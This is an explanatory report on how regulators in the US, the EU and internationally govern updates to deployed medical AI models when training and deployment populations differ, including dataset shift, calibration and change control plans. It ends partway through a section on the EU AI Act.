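# Governing updates to deployed AI when the training data come from a different population

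## How deployed models are updated and why the population matters

A medical AI model is software that has learned from past patients' records to estimate something about new patients, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Most countries legally treat software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, which a regulator must authorise before a company may sell it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 1,016 AI-enabled devices on its list by March 2025.

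Manufacturers continue to change their models after authorisation by collecting more data, retraining, and releasing new versions. The people, sites and equipment that the data come from are the training population, and those the model is used with are the deployment population. The two rarely match exactly, and sometimes they hardly overlap. An update can therefore improve a model for the patients whose data went into the update, but do nothing for patients at another hospital or make the model worse for them. Much of the regulation of updates aims to find out, before anyone is harmed, which of these has happened.

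### What an update can change

The deepest change is to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns a patient's data into an output. Retraining produces new weights, which may change how the model ranks patients, so someone near the bottom of the old model's list can move to the top.

A manufacturer can also change how a model's output is used without changing the weights. Many models produce a score between 0 and 1, and an alarm sounds when the score reaches a decision threshold, such as 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises the model's sensitivity, the share of ill patients for whom the alarm sounds. It also lowers the specificity, the share of healthy patients for whom there is no alarm.

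Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the events occur. The FDA's glossary of digital health and AI terms gives the example of a model that assigns a group of patients a 20% probability of breast cancer. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 of them have the disease. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it predicts half of each patient's true risk. Recalibration is a simple way to fix this, since it rescales the probabilities without changing the order of the patients.

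Updates can also extend a model to new inputs or new groups of patients. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency replaced with a new version in August 2025, lists several kinds of change that a manufacturer might plan for. The manufacturer might retrain a model on new data from within the intended population to improve its performance. It might add a new source of input, such as a different make of scanner, or a new type of input, such as the patient's age. It might also extend a device to a specific subpopulation once it has enough data on that group. New scanners and new groups raise the question of whether the training data represent the patients the device will serve. Retraining raises the same question less obviously, because data "from within the intended population" can still come from only a small part of that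 population.

How often deployed models change varies widely. A locked model gives the same output for the same input until its manufacturer releases a new version. A continuously learning model, also called an adaptive or continual one, has a defined process for changing its own behaviour as new data come in. In December 2024 the trade publication MedTech Dive described the AI devices then on the US market as locked. The manufacturer of a locked model may still release a new version every year or every month, and each release can shift the model's behaviour as much as continuous learning would. Unlike continuous learning, though, a release gives someone an occasion to test the model.

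Updates also differ in reach. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators agree on common principles, distinguishes global from local changes. A global update is the same for every copy in use, while a local update differs by site or by patient. Software may apply either kind automatically, or a person may have to review the change and act. Local updates are often a natural way to handle differences between hospitals, but they increase the number of versions in use, and a test of one hospital's version is weak evidence about another's.

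### Training, tuning and test data

Developers divide their data into training, tuning and test data. The algorithm sets the model's weights from the training data. Developers use the tuning data to compare a small number of trained candidates and choose between designs. They keep the test data out of training and use them to estimate how well the finished model works.

Machine-learning researchers often call the tuning stage "validation". Device regulators use the word to mean objective evidence that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. The FDA avoids the researchers' usage for this reason, and the draft of IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) also warns of conflicting interpretations. A company that says it "validated" an update may therefore mean that it tried a few settings and kept the best.

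It is good practice to sequester the test data, which means keeping them from the developers so that nobody can tune the model to them. Sequestration guards against inflated test results but not against a mismatch of populations. If a company randomly sets aside a fifth of one hospital's patients as a sequestered test set, the results will fairly reflect the model's performance at that hospital but provide no information about its performance at any other. Under the FDA's 2024 text, test data should be independent and should generally also come from several sites, different from those that supplied the training and tuning data.

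### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. The usual notation writes x for what the model receives (age, blood pressure, the pixels of an image) and y for what it has to predict (ill or not ill). P(x) is then the mix of inputs, P(y) the frequency of the outcome, and P(y|x) the probability of the outcome for patients who look like x. The full description of a population is the joint distribution P(x, y), which factors in two ways:

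P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

The main kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used for a younger group. A 40-year-old with given symptoms and test results has the same risk in either population, but the training data include few 40-year-olds, so the model's estimates for them may be poor.

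Under label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays the same. For example, a disease becomes more or less common, but patients who have it show the same symptoms as before. This happens over time during an outbreak, and at a single moment between two hospitals with different rates of the same disease.

Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so identical patients have different correct answers before and after the change. For example, when specialists replaced the Sepsis-2 definition with Sepsis-3, the criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs. A patient with a fever, a fast pulse and healthy organs could count as a case under the old definition but not under the new one. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that a model can become "time-locked" to outdated standards in this way.

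These categories can be hard to tell apart. When a disease becomes rarer and nothing else changes, P(y|x) also falls, because the same symptoms are now less likely to indicate that disease. Someone who looks only at P(y|x) can therefore mistake label shift for concept shift. Checking whether patients with the disease still have the same symptoms distinguishes the two. Butler and colleagues also describe a fourth pattern, in which P(y) stays the same but P(x|y) changes, as when a new scanner renders the same tumour differently. They add that several shifts usually occur together in healthcare.

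Their paper opens with an invented hospital case that shows why it matters to diagnose the cause of a model's failure. A sepsis model works well at the hospital where it was developed but fails at a second one. Investigators find that the inputs have a different distribution there, so they apply importance weighting, a standard correction for covariate shift that gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment and the same patient would produce different numbers at each. The right repair was to correct the measurements. Investigators could detect a difference by comparing the inputs statistically, but they needed to know how the data were produced to choose that repair.

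### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each use a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients. The disease affects 20% of patients at Hospital A and 2% at Hospital B.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Patients without it | 800 | 980 |
| Correct alarms (90% of the ill) | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms (10% of the healthy) | 80 | 98 |
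| Share of alarms that are correct | 180 of 260, about 69% | 18 of 116, about 16% |

A doctor at Hospital A can treat an alarm as probably right. At Hospital B, five alarms in six are false, and staff who learn this may start to ignore them. Both hospitals use the same model, with the same sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy (90% at both). An acceptance test that measured only those figures would pass the model at both hospitals and miss the difference in how often its alarms are right.

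Suppose the manufacturer now retrains the model on another 100,000 patients from Hospital A, where one patient in five is ill. The new records will make the risk estimates for Hospital A more precise, but they contain no information about how common the disease is at Hospital B. Even if retraining raises sensitivity and specificity to 95%, the share of correct alarms rises to 83% at Hospital A and only 28% at Hospital B. To reach 69% at Hospital B with sensitivity kept at 90%, the model would need a specificity of about 99.2%, or eight false alarms among 980 healthy patients.

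If the model reports risks, they will also be wrong at Hospital B, but simple arithmetic can correct them if label shift is the only difference between the hospitals. The odds that a patient is ill are 1 to 4 at Hospital A and 1 to 49 at Hospital B, so a model that is well calibrated at Hospital A gives odds about twelve times too high at Hospital B. A patient there who is assigned a 50% risk has an actual risk of about 7.5%. The correction requires one number, the frequency of the disease at Hospital B, which someone has to measure there. Guan and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a model from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate underpredicts risk at one with a 20% rate.

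Recalibration corrects the predicted risks, so Hospital B can choose a sensible threshold, but it does not make the model better at distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones. Reducing false alarms will still mean missing some more cases. It is also optimistic to assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new population. Butler and colleagues give the example of models developed on hospital wards and then used in general practice, where patients tend to be at an earlier stage of disease. The disease is then both rarer and harder to detect, so correcting for frequency alone will not be enough.

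Some methods adapt the whole model to a new site, but they need samples from that site. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites discouraging results for methods that try to do without such samples. In one cited study, several state-of-the-art techniques failed to improve predictions of death across the hospitals in eICU, a large intensive-care dataset.

### Drift, and updates that come from elsewhere

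People use the word "drift" for two different problems. The FDA's definition of data drift covers both differences between the development data and clinical practice and changes in patients, diseases and data collection over time. Guan and colleagues explain that both can be detected by computing a distance between two datasets and raising a warning when it exceeds a preset limit, so using one word for both does little harm in detection. But the remedies differ, so it is clearer to use "drift" only for change over time.

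In this narrower sense, drift occurs when the model stays the same while treatments or the mix of patients change, or a new disease appears. COVID-19, for example, had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and before that hospitals recorded it as pneumonia or respiratory distress. The decline in a model's performance can be hard to see. Guan and colleagues review a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years, in which the models kept ranking patients about as well as before while their predicted risks moved away from the real rates. Retraining on recent patients from the same hospital is a sensible response because those patients belong to the population that the model serves.

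The other problem comes from retraining, the usual remedy for drift, when the population hasn't changed. The manufacturer retrains the model on data from Hospital A and sends the new version to everyone, including Hospital B, whose patient population is the same as last year. A monitor that compares this month's inputs at Hospital B with last month's will raise no warning, because the inputs haven't changed. To detect any harm, someone has to run the old and new versions on the same patients from Hospital B and check both against what happened to those patients.

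That comparison is difficult, particularly for a small hospital. Among 1,000 patients at Hospital B, only 20 have the disease. If the new version catches 18 of them, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but with so few cases the data are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The hospital could therefore miss a serious loss of sensitivity. Pooling data from several hospitals narrows the range but averages over the differences between hospitals that are in question.

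The same difficulty arises within a single hospital. Subgroup performance is how well a model works in one part of the population, such as an age group, a sex, a hospital or a scanner type. If an update raises sensitivity from 90% to 92% for a group containing nine in ten of the ill patients, but lowers it from 90% to 80% for the remaining tenth, overall sensitivity rises to 90.8%. Anyone who looks only at the average would approve an update that doubles the number of missed cases in the smaller group. Guan and colleagues describe a known mechanism for such losses, called catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns from new data can lose what it had learned about rare conditions or particular groups of patients.

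Adding more training data will not fix a population mismatch if the new data come from the same population as the old. Butler and colleagues observe that developers sometimes choose training data because they are easy to get, and that even models with very large training sets remain vulnerable if they are used in a different setting. The IMDRF draft calls for manufacturers' data to represent the equipment and collection sites as well as the patients. Where that is not feasible, it suggests telling users about the gap and adding safeguards such as further local validation. Without such checks, a failing model may appear to be working normally. *dashi* (2026), a paper on a software library for measuring dataset shift, uses the term "silent failures" for systems that keep producing predictions, with no warning, after the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

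### Routes to market and recalls

In the United States, the rules for an update depend on how the device first reached the market. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the guidance now in force, covers AI devices on three routes. Under 510(k), a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the "predicate". De Novo is for devices that have no predicate and pose low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and requires evidence that gives a reasonable assurance of the device's own safety and effectiveness.

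After any of these, a manufacturer must generally return to the FDA before making a change that affects the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The exception is a change covered by a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes and their tests that the agency authorised along with the device.

A recall is the correction or removal of a marketed device that breaks the rules or may cause harm. A software fix can be a recall, even though nobody returns the device. An update is a recall, rather than a routine improvement, if the version it replaces breaks the rules or may cause harm. The two kinds of update can look identical to the hospital that installs them.

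## The United States: change control plans for medical AI

A manufacturer may be able to improve its model every few months, but under the ordinary American rules each significant improvement needs a new application to the FDA, and the company may decide that the application costs more than the improvement is worth. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews the method for making and testing a change before the change exists, and the company can later apply that method without asking again. Patient safety then depends heavily on the tests in the plan, because nobody at the FDA examines the new version before it is used on patients.

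### From discussion paper to statute

The FDA first described such a plan in April 2019, in a discussion paper with 18 questions for the public, and reaffirmed its commitment in an action plan in January 2021. It tried the idea out before there was a new law. The first plans emerged as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert.

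Congress gave the FDA explicit authority in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a consultancy's transcript of the FDA's text, includes a summary of it. A change that would otherwise need a new 510(k), or a supplement to a premarket approval, needs neither if it is consistent with a plan that the FDA has cleared or approved. The agency may require the plan to include labelling for safe use as the device changes, notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan, and performance requirements for the changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that a device with premarket approval must also remain safe and effective to qualify. In a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff pointed out that the section covers every type of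 device, not only software or AI.

The FDA took longer to issue detailed guidance for AI devices, publishing a draft in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The final version covered AI in general rather than only machine learning, but Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found few differences from the draft in the permitted changes or the required contents of a plan. The FDA issued the version now in force on 18 August 2025.

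That last revision seems to have been mainly political. *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025), a newsletter, describes it in one line as removing references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The 2024 text had cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose five principles include protection against algorithmic discrimination. The recommendations on bias did not depend on that citation and remain in the guidance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the August 2025 text, lists strategies to reduce bias in the data, an assessment of "unintended bias" for every planned change, and monitoring for changes in performance in subpopulations.

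Their summary does not mention race or ethnicity by name, but the 2024 definitions called for data representative "with respect to race, ethnicity, disease severity, gender, age" or other characteristics as appropriate. Conti and DiAngelo (2025) reported in *FDA updates guidance language, forms to align with Trump executive order* that the FDA had begun early in 2025 to replace "gender" with "sex" in its documents to follow an executive order, so "gender" is the word in that list most likely to have been removed.

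The guidance is not binding, and a company may propose another approach that satisfies the law. But an authorised plan becomes part of the description of the device. If the company departs from it, the device may become "adulterated" or "misbranded", the legal terms for a product that the company may not sell.

### What goes into a plan

A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists the changes the company intends to make, which should be specific, limited in number and verifiable. It also states how often updates may occur, whether they are automatic or require a person to act, and whether they are global or local. The changes must stay within the device's intended use and, generally, within its indications for use, which name the condition and the patients the device is for.

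The modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and release each change. A traceability table links every listed change to the methods that apply to it, so a reviewer can see whether any change lacks a test.

In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first individually and then in combination. The combined assessment matters because changes that are harmless alone can cause harm together. For example, a company might add a new make of scanner that produces slightly lower scores, and separately raise the decision threshold to reduce false alarms. Each change might pass its own test, but together they could push many ill patients scanned on the new machine below the threshold.

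Plans are optional, and only a minority of authorised AI devices have one. A company without a plan must submit each significant change separately. Plans do not cover minor changes that would not need a submission anyway. The company documents those in its quality system, the internal procedures that device makers must maintain.

### The modification protocol and the population

The modification protocol provides most of a hospital's protection against an update trained on patients from elsewhere. Its four components are data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

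Under data management, the company explains how it will collect the training, tuning and test data, establish the correct answer for each case, and sequester the test data. The data should represent the intended use population and the settings where people will use the device. The FDA's preference for test data from sites that supplied no training data also applies here.

In the earlier example of a model retrained on Hospital A's patients and used at Hospital B, the manufacturer could not normally test the model on a held-back share of the Hospital A patients and would have to find test patients elsewhere. This is a real but loose safeguard. The 2024 definitions use the words "typically" and "generally", so a company can argue for an exception, and they do not guarantee that any of the other sites will resemble Hospital B. Test results from ten large teaching hospitals, for example, may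 be a poor guide to how the model will perform at a small rural one.

The retraining component covers which parts of the model may change, what triggers retraining, and how the manufacturer will prevent overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training patients that do not recur in others. The FDA largely lets the manufacturer choose the triggers, which might include gathering a set number of new cases or detecting drift through monitoring.

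The company sets the study design, performance measures, statistical analysis and acceptance criteria for the performance evaluation before it has a new model to test. It must show that the update achieves its aim without degrading anything else. An update meant to reduce false alarms, for example, should not cause the device to miss more ill patients. The company compares the new version with both the original device and the latest release, since comparing it only with the latest release would let small losses add up over successive updates. If the update fails to meet an acceptance criterion, the company records the failure and does not release it.

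Because an average result can hide harm to a minority of patients, the FDA also expects the plan to name high-risk subgroups for separate attention. This helps only the groups named, so a plan that lists age, sex and scanner type could miss a loss of performance in patients transferred from other hospitals. Even a named group may have too few patients to test. The guidance does not set a minimum number of patients for each subgroup or a maximum acceptable loss of performance, so the company proposes those figures and the FDA's reviewers accept or reject them.

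The update procedures set out how the company will deliver the new version, test its cybersecurity, tell users, and monitor performance in real use. They also include rollback criteria, the results that would make the company withdraw the update and restore the previous version. According to Brown and Szewczyk, the monitoring should be able to detect adverse events, drift and changes in performance in subpopulations. Labelling should state that the device has an authorised plan and, as updates arrive, summarise what changed, the evidence for the change, and which inputs and outputs it affects. A careful hospital could use that summary to see that an update drew on patients unlike its own, but it would still have to find out for itself how the update affects its patients.

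A company that updates its model locally has to justify giving one site or patient a different model from the rest. It often has a good reason, such as different equipment or a different frequency of disease. But the acceptance test then has to work at each site separately, and a site like Hospital B has too few ill patients to measure sensitivity with confidence. The company could require a minimum number of local cases before it allows a local update, though small hospitals would then seldom get one.

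### What sends a company back to the FDA

A company with an authorised plan can release an update, after documenting it, if the change is in the description of modifications, the company followed the methods in the protocol, and the result met the performance specifications. Otherwise, the company has to assess the change under the ordinary rules for device modifications, which in most cases leads to a new submission.

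| Event | Consequence under the guidance |
|---|---|
| A retraining trigger in the plan occurs | The company retrains by the planned method and tests the result |
| A listed change passes all its tests | The company documents and releases it, with no new submission |
| A listed change misses an acceptance criterion | The company records the failure and does not release it under the plan |
| Monitoring results meet the rollback criteria | The company restores the earlier version |
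| The company uses a method that differs from the protocol | Assessment under the ordinary rules, usually a new submission |
| The company wants a change that is not in the plan | Assessment under the ordinary rules, usually a new submission |
| The company wants to alter the plan itself | Usually a new submission |
| The company significantly changes the device outside the plan | A new submission, in which it must establish the plan again |

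The last row follows from the FDA's position that a plan belongs only to the version of the device that the agency authorised it with. Smaller revisions to a plan can sometimes take a shorter route called a "special 510(k)". FDA staff said in the webinar that this route may be suitable when a manufacturer is changing its own device and plan, and well-established methods exist to evaluate the change.

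A measured difference between the training and deployment populations could count as drift under the FDA's broad definition, but it is not a separate trigger. The company decides in its plan what to measure and how large a difference calls for action. Crossing that limit would normally lead to more retraining or testing by the company, not a new review by the FDA.

Under the guidance, if a competitor's device has a change control plan and a company uses it as the predicate for a 510(k), the company must compare its product with the device as it was before any changes under the plan. Once the FDA has separately cleared a later version, the company can use that version instead. Without this rule, an update that no regulator had examined could become the standard for another company's product.

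The guidance describes six hypothetical devices to show which changes a plan can cover and which need a new submission. For patient-monitoring software, the plan covers retraining to reduce false alarms, but not adding a claim that the software can predict something. A tool that assesses skin lesions may be extended to more smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification. Adding thermal imaging or offering the tool directly to patients would require a new submission.

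In one example of local retraining, software recommends ventilator settings, and the plan allows the company to retrain it on data from a particular site. If the company follows the protocol and the retrained model meets the acceptance criteria, the company can release the local version without a new submission to the FDA. It needs a new submission if it retrains on the same site's data but changes the reference standard, the accepted correct answer against which it scores the model.

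The distinction makes sense because the acceptance criteria are only as meaningful as the answers used to score the model. Suppose the original standard was the judgement of an expert panel, and the company replaces it with the settings that the hospital's own doctors chose. The model could then score higher by copying local habits, good or bad. As with the move from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, the correct answers would be different, so a rise from 90% before the change to 92% after it would not show that the model had improved.

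In one imaging case, a company needs a new submission if it retrains the model on data from a population outside the device's intended use, even if the software and training method are otherwise the same. For a device authorised for adults, scans of children would be an example of such data.

This trigger depends on which patients the label covers, and the label describes them much more crudely than actual populations differ. A company that adds children's scans to an adult model has to go back to the FDA, but one that retrains the same model entirely on adults from one city does not, because those adults and the patients at the hospitals using the model are all within the intended use, however little they resemble each other at most of those hospitals. Whether the second update is safe for the other hospitals depends on the data management and performance evaluation in the protocol, and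 therefore on how demanding the FDA's reviewers were when they authorised the plan.

### The argument over scope

Manufacturers have complained that the FDA permits too few changes. Commenters on the 2023 draft asked it to allow more types of modification, and staff said in the webinar that the final guidance added some. BioWorld's *FDA's AI PCCP final guidance relaxes indication for use restrictions* reported that the FDA had also loosened the limit on changes to a device's indications for use, which probably explains why changes must now only "generally" stay within them. Still, a company cannot use a plan to add a new kind of prediction or turn a tool for doctors into one for patients, even with excellent evidence that the new version works.

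The FDA keeps plans narrow because it has to assess the changes in advance. The review of the plan replaces the later review of the device, so the agency needs to know what the company will change and what test result would show that the change was safe. Reviewers can assess a plan for a model to accept images from a second make of scanner, but not a promise to "improve the model as new uses emerge", because they would not know which patients to require in the test set. Staff also stressed that the guidance does not list every acceptable change, and that the team reviewing each device decides which changes are suitable.

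The FDA has the stronger argument on population mismatch. The changes that companies most want to add, such as new claims and new users, tend to bring in patients for whom the existing evidence is weakest. The complaint is more persuasive when a company wants to fix poor performance in a group the device already serves, but the guidance allows that fix if the company can specify the group and the test. The harder problem is that many companies will not know in advance which group will need it.

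### Generative AI and changes made by someone else

A change control plan assumes that the manufacturer decides when its model changes. That assumption can be wrong when a device relies on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and may alter for its own reasons. The FDA raises this problem, among others, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper about devices that produce text, images or other content. The paper is not draft guidance, proposes no new policy, and does not address whether the FDA already has the legal authority for the approaches it describes.

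Few such devices exist. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one near-exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. According to the consultancy, UpDoc converses with the patient, but a fixed protocol underlies the conversation.

The paper distinguishes updates by the device's manufacturer, updates by the foundation model's developer, and continuing evolution of the model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering options ranging from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to authorisation before release, depending on the change. A predetermined plan is one option between these. The agency also asks how a manufacturer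 should detect a change in someone else's model, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers.

In 2024, Innolitics proposed that the manufacturer run the same performance test every night, so that an unannounced change to the model by the cloud provider would show up in the results. This would be a good way to detect changes in the model, but it would not detect changes in the patients, because the test cases stay the same. It also would not show how the altered model performs on a group that the test cases leave out.

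The same distinction applies to the FDA's options for monitoring. One is periodic re-benchmarking, in which the manufacturer repeats its pre-authorisation tests and compares the results with the original thresholds. Independent clinicians could also review a sample of real inputs and outputs, which could reveal problems in how the AI performs on a hospital's own patients. A third is to monitor for drift. The FDA also asks who should be responsible for monitoring, which hospitals and professional societies could share with manufacturers, and whether other AI systems could do some of the supervision.

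Testing may be harder for generative devices than for conventional models, for which a company can try to assemble a representative sample of inputs. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports the agency's concern that the inputs to generative devices are too varied for any such sample to cover in practice. Patients can phrase a question in many different ways, which also increases the number of relevant subgroups. The FDA's proposed benchmarks include performance across dialects, accents, literacy levels and demographic groups. They would apply to the finished device, not just the foundation model.

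The FDA suggests a voluntary "master file" to help manufacturers that know little about the foundation model their product is built on. The model's developer would give the agency confidential information, such as the origin of its training data, results by subgroup, and commitments to notify others of updates. Manufacturers could then refer to the file in their own applications. The agency acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information, and it asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

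The most contested question the FDA raises is whether it should accept more uncertainty before authorising a device in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells services to device companies, strongly supports this trade and says openly that it would save those companies money. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one population at one moment, while monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict. This argument is sound but incomplete, because monitoring detects harm only after some patients have been harmed. For a rare disease or a small subgroup, it could also take a long time to collect enough cases to detect a drop in performance.

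In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that the trade would be easy to make. The ideas for monitoring after authorisation may need new legal powers. Existing quality rules also require manufacturers to verify a released product when they change its design, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. Lenz adds that earlier FDA guidance already allowed later data to fill gaps in the initial evidence, but the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. A more basic problem, she argues, is that manufacturers are supposed to derive acceptance criteria from a device's design requirements, and the paper does not discuss how to write those requirements for a device with variable outputs.

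The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from the news service of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), counted more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The commenters included patients, healthcare providers and medical technology firms (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents manufacturers, foundation model providers and health systems among others, broadly supported a risk-based approach. It wanted clearer criteria for assigning devices to risk categories, and it warned against sharp boundaries at which a small difference in description would bring much heavier requirements. It also objected to the FDA's proposal to assess "competency", which was loosely modelled on the licensing of doctors. The Chamber preferred to test specific tasks under defined conditions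 of use, to show where a system performs reliably. Such tests would be better than a general score for judging whether a system works in a different population, provided that the conditions of use specify the patients and sites as well as the task.

A separate draft guidance, which the FDA (2025) issued in January 2025, could eventually fill some gaps for AI devices of all kinds. It gives recommendations on managing a device over its whole life and on what to include in an application. Industry received it poorly, according to McCarty (2025) in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*. Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA’s Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, still described it as a draft in February 2026, so a manufacturer could treat it as a sign of the FDA's thinking but not as settled policy.

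### Models that the FDA does not review

These rules apply only to software that legally counts as a medical device and that a company has to submit to the FDA. Federal law excludes some software that supports health professionals' decisions. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, rather than having to rely on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exclusion. The FDA updated its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026, and HLC's *AI as health care* describes the result as lighter oversight for tools that meet the condition. The boundary is still unclear for generative AI, since the August paper does not settle which functions are devices.

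Independent review protects patients from some errors but is poorly suited to population mismatch. A doctor at Hospital B can check that a tool used the right blood pressure and that its reasoning is plausible, but she cannot tell from one patient that the tool was calibrated where the disease is far more common. Someone can detect that error only by comparing many predictions with the patients' outcomes.

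Many models that hospitals build for their own patients also never reach the FDA. The hospital does not market the model, so it files no application that could include a change control plan. It has the advantage that it can train the model on the population it will serve. But it may retrain whenever it likes, without acceptance criteria that an outsider has approved. The training data may also no longer match the patients if the hospital shares the model with a partner hospital or takes over a new clinic.

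Another federal rule, known as HTI-1, covers some of these tools when they are supplied with the software that hospitals use for patient records. The Department of Health and Human Services finalised it in December 2023 for vendors that want federal certification of their record systems. From January 2025, a vendor that supplied a predictive tool as part of a certified system had to give users facts about it, including the data used in development, any external validation, measures of performance, and the schedule for updating and revalidating the tool. The rule sets no minimum level of performance, and a vendor could comply even if it disclosed that nobody had tested its model at a second hospital. The rule also applies to vendors rather than hospitals, so a hospital that builds its own model has no matching duty to disclose these facts.

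In December 2025 the department proposed a deregulatory rule, known as HTI-5, that would remove these disclosure requirements, often called the "model card" provisions. Under the proposal, a hospital would have to use its contract with a vendor to find out where the vendor had validated its model or when the vendor would next update it.

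## Rules on model updates in other jurisdictions

Regulators outside the United States have mostly accepted the idea of agreeing on a plan for updates in advance, but they have put it into law at very different speeds. A company that sells one model in several countries may be able to release an update in one while it waits for approval in another.

### The international principles

The IMDRF document on change control plans, which regulators call N90, is the closest thing to a common standard. It has no legal force, and some countries do not accept such plans. Its five principles are those the American, Canadian and British regulators published jointly in October 2023 for machine-learning devices. A plan should be "focused and bounded", meaning that it covers specific changes within the device's original intended use. It should be risk-based and evidence-based, with data collected throughout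 the product's life to show that the benefits still outweigh the risks. It should be transparent, so that users know how the software performs before and after each change. Finally, it should take a "total product lifecycle" perspective, meaning that the manufacturer keeps taking users' experience and new data into account.

N90 limits planned updates to the original intended use, but a footnote allows updates that use newer data "to expand the subset of an existing patient population". Suppose a stroke model is authorised for adults, but the manufacturer had data on few patients under 50 and advised against using the model for them. The manufacturer could plan to collect data on younger adults and extend the model to them later without a new application. This is a good way to repair a population mismatch, but the model could be extended to a new group of patients based on evidence that no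 regulator has examined, and N90 sets no minimum for that evidence. Acceptance criteria should be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful", and the manufacturer should describe its data, but N90 contains no test of whether the data resemble the patients.

N90 also covers local updates. It warns that some jurisdictions may not allow them and says manufacturers should consider how they interact with global updates. In the earlier example, the model's odds at Hospital B were about twelve times too high, so the hospital might install a local correction that divides them by twelve. If the manufacturer then releases a global update that is well calibrated for hospitals like B, the local correction will still divide the odds by twelve, and a patient with a true risk of 7.5% will appear to have a risk below 1%.

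Reliance, in which one regulator bases its decision partly on another's, is a further complication. N90 notes that change plans may affect questions such as generalisability in these cases. The relying regulator already accepts a product that someone else has tested, but with a change plan it also accepts future versions, which the company may test entirely on patients in the other country.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

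The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies across industries and places most of its duties on the "providers" of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Under Article 43(4), it needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification", even if only its current user will use the modified system.

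Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

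Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes. This is the European counterpart of the American plan, though the Act does not divide the documentation of these changes into set parts or list what a retraining protocol should contain.

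A company can probably plan the retraining of a locked model too, although this is not obvious from the text. The exception mentions only systems that continue to learn, and the recital describes them as "automatically adapting", whereas most medical models are locked. However, the definition in Article 3(23) applies to every kind of system, and it already excludes any change that the provider planned in the initial assessment. A cautious company would still want its assessor to confirm this reading.

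The Act also covers changes made by a hospital, because under Article 25 anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 law amending the Act, specifies what the original provider must then hand over, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. These would be valuable to a hospital that retrained a purchased model on its own patients, but to get them it would have to take on a provider's legal duties, which few hospitals could easily do.

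### Data, feedback loops and monitoring

Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act addresses population mismatch more directly than anything in the American guidance. Training, validation and test data must take account of the particular features of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system is meant to be used. A difference between countries is geographical, and a difference between a hospital ward and a general practice is contextual or functional.

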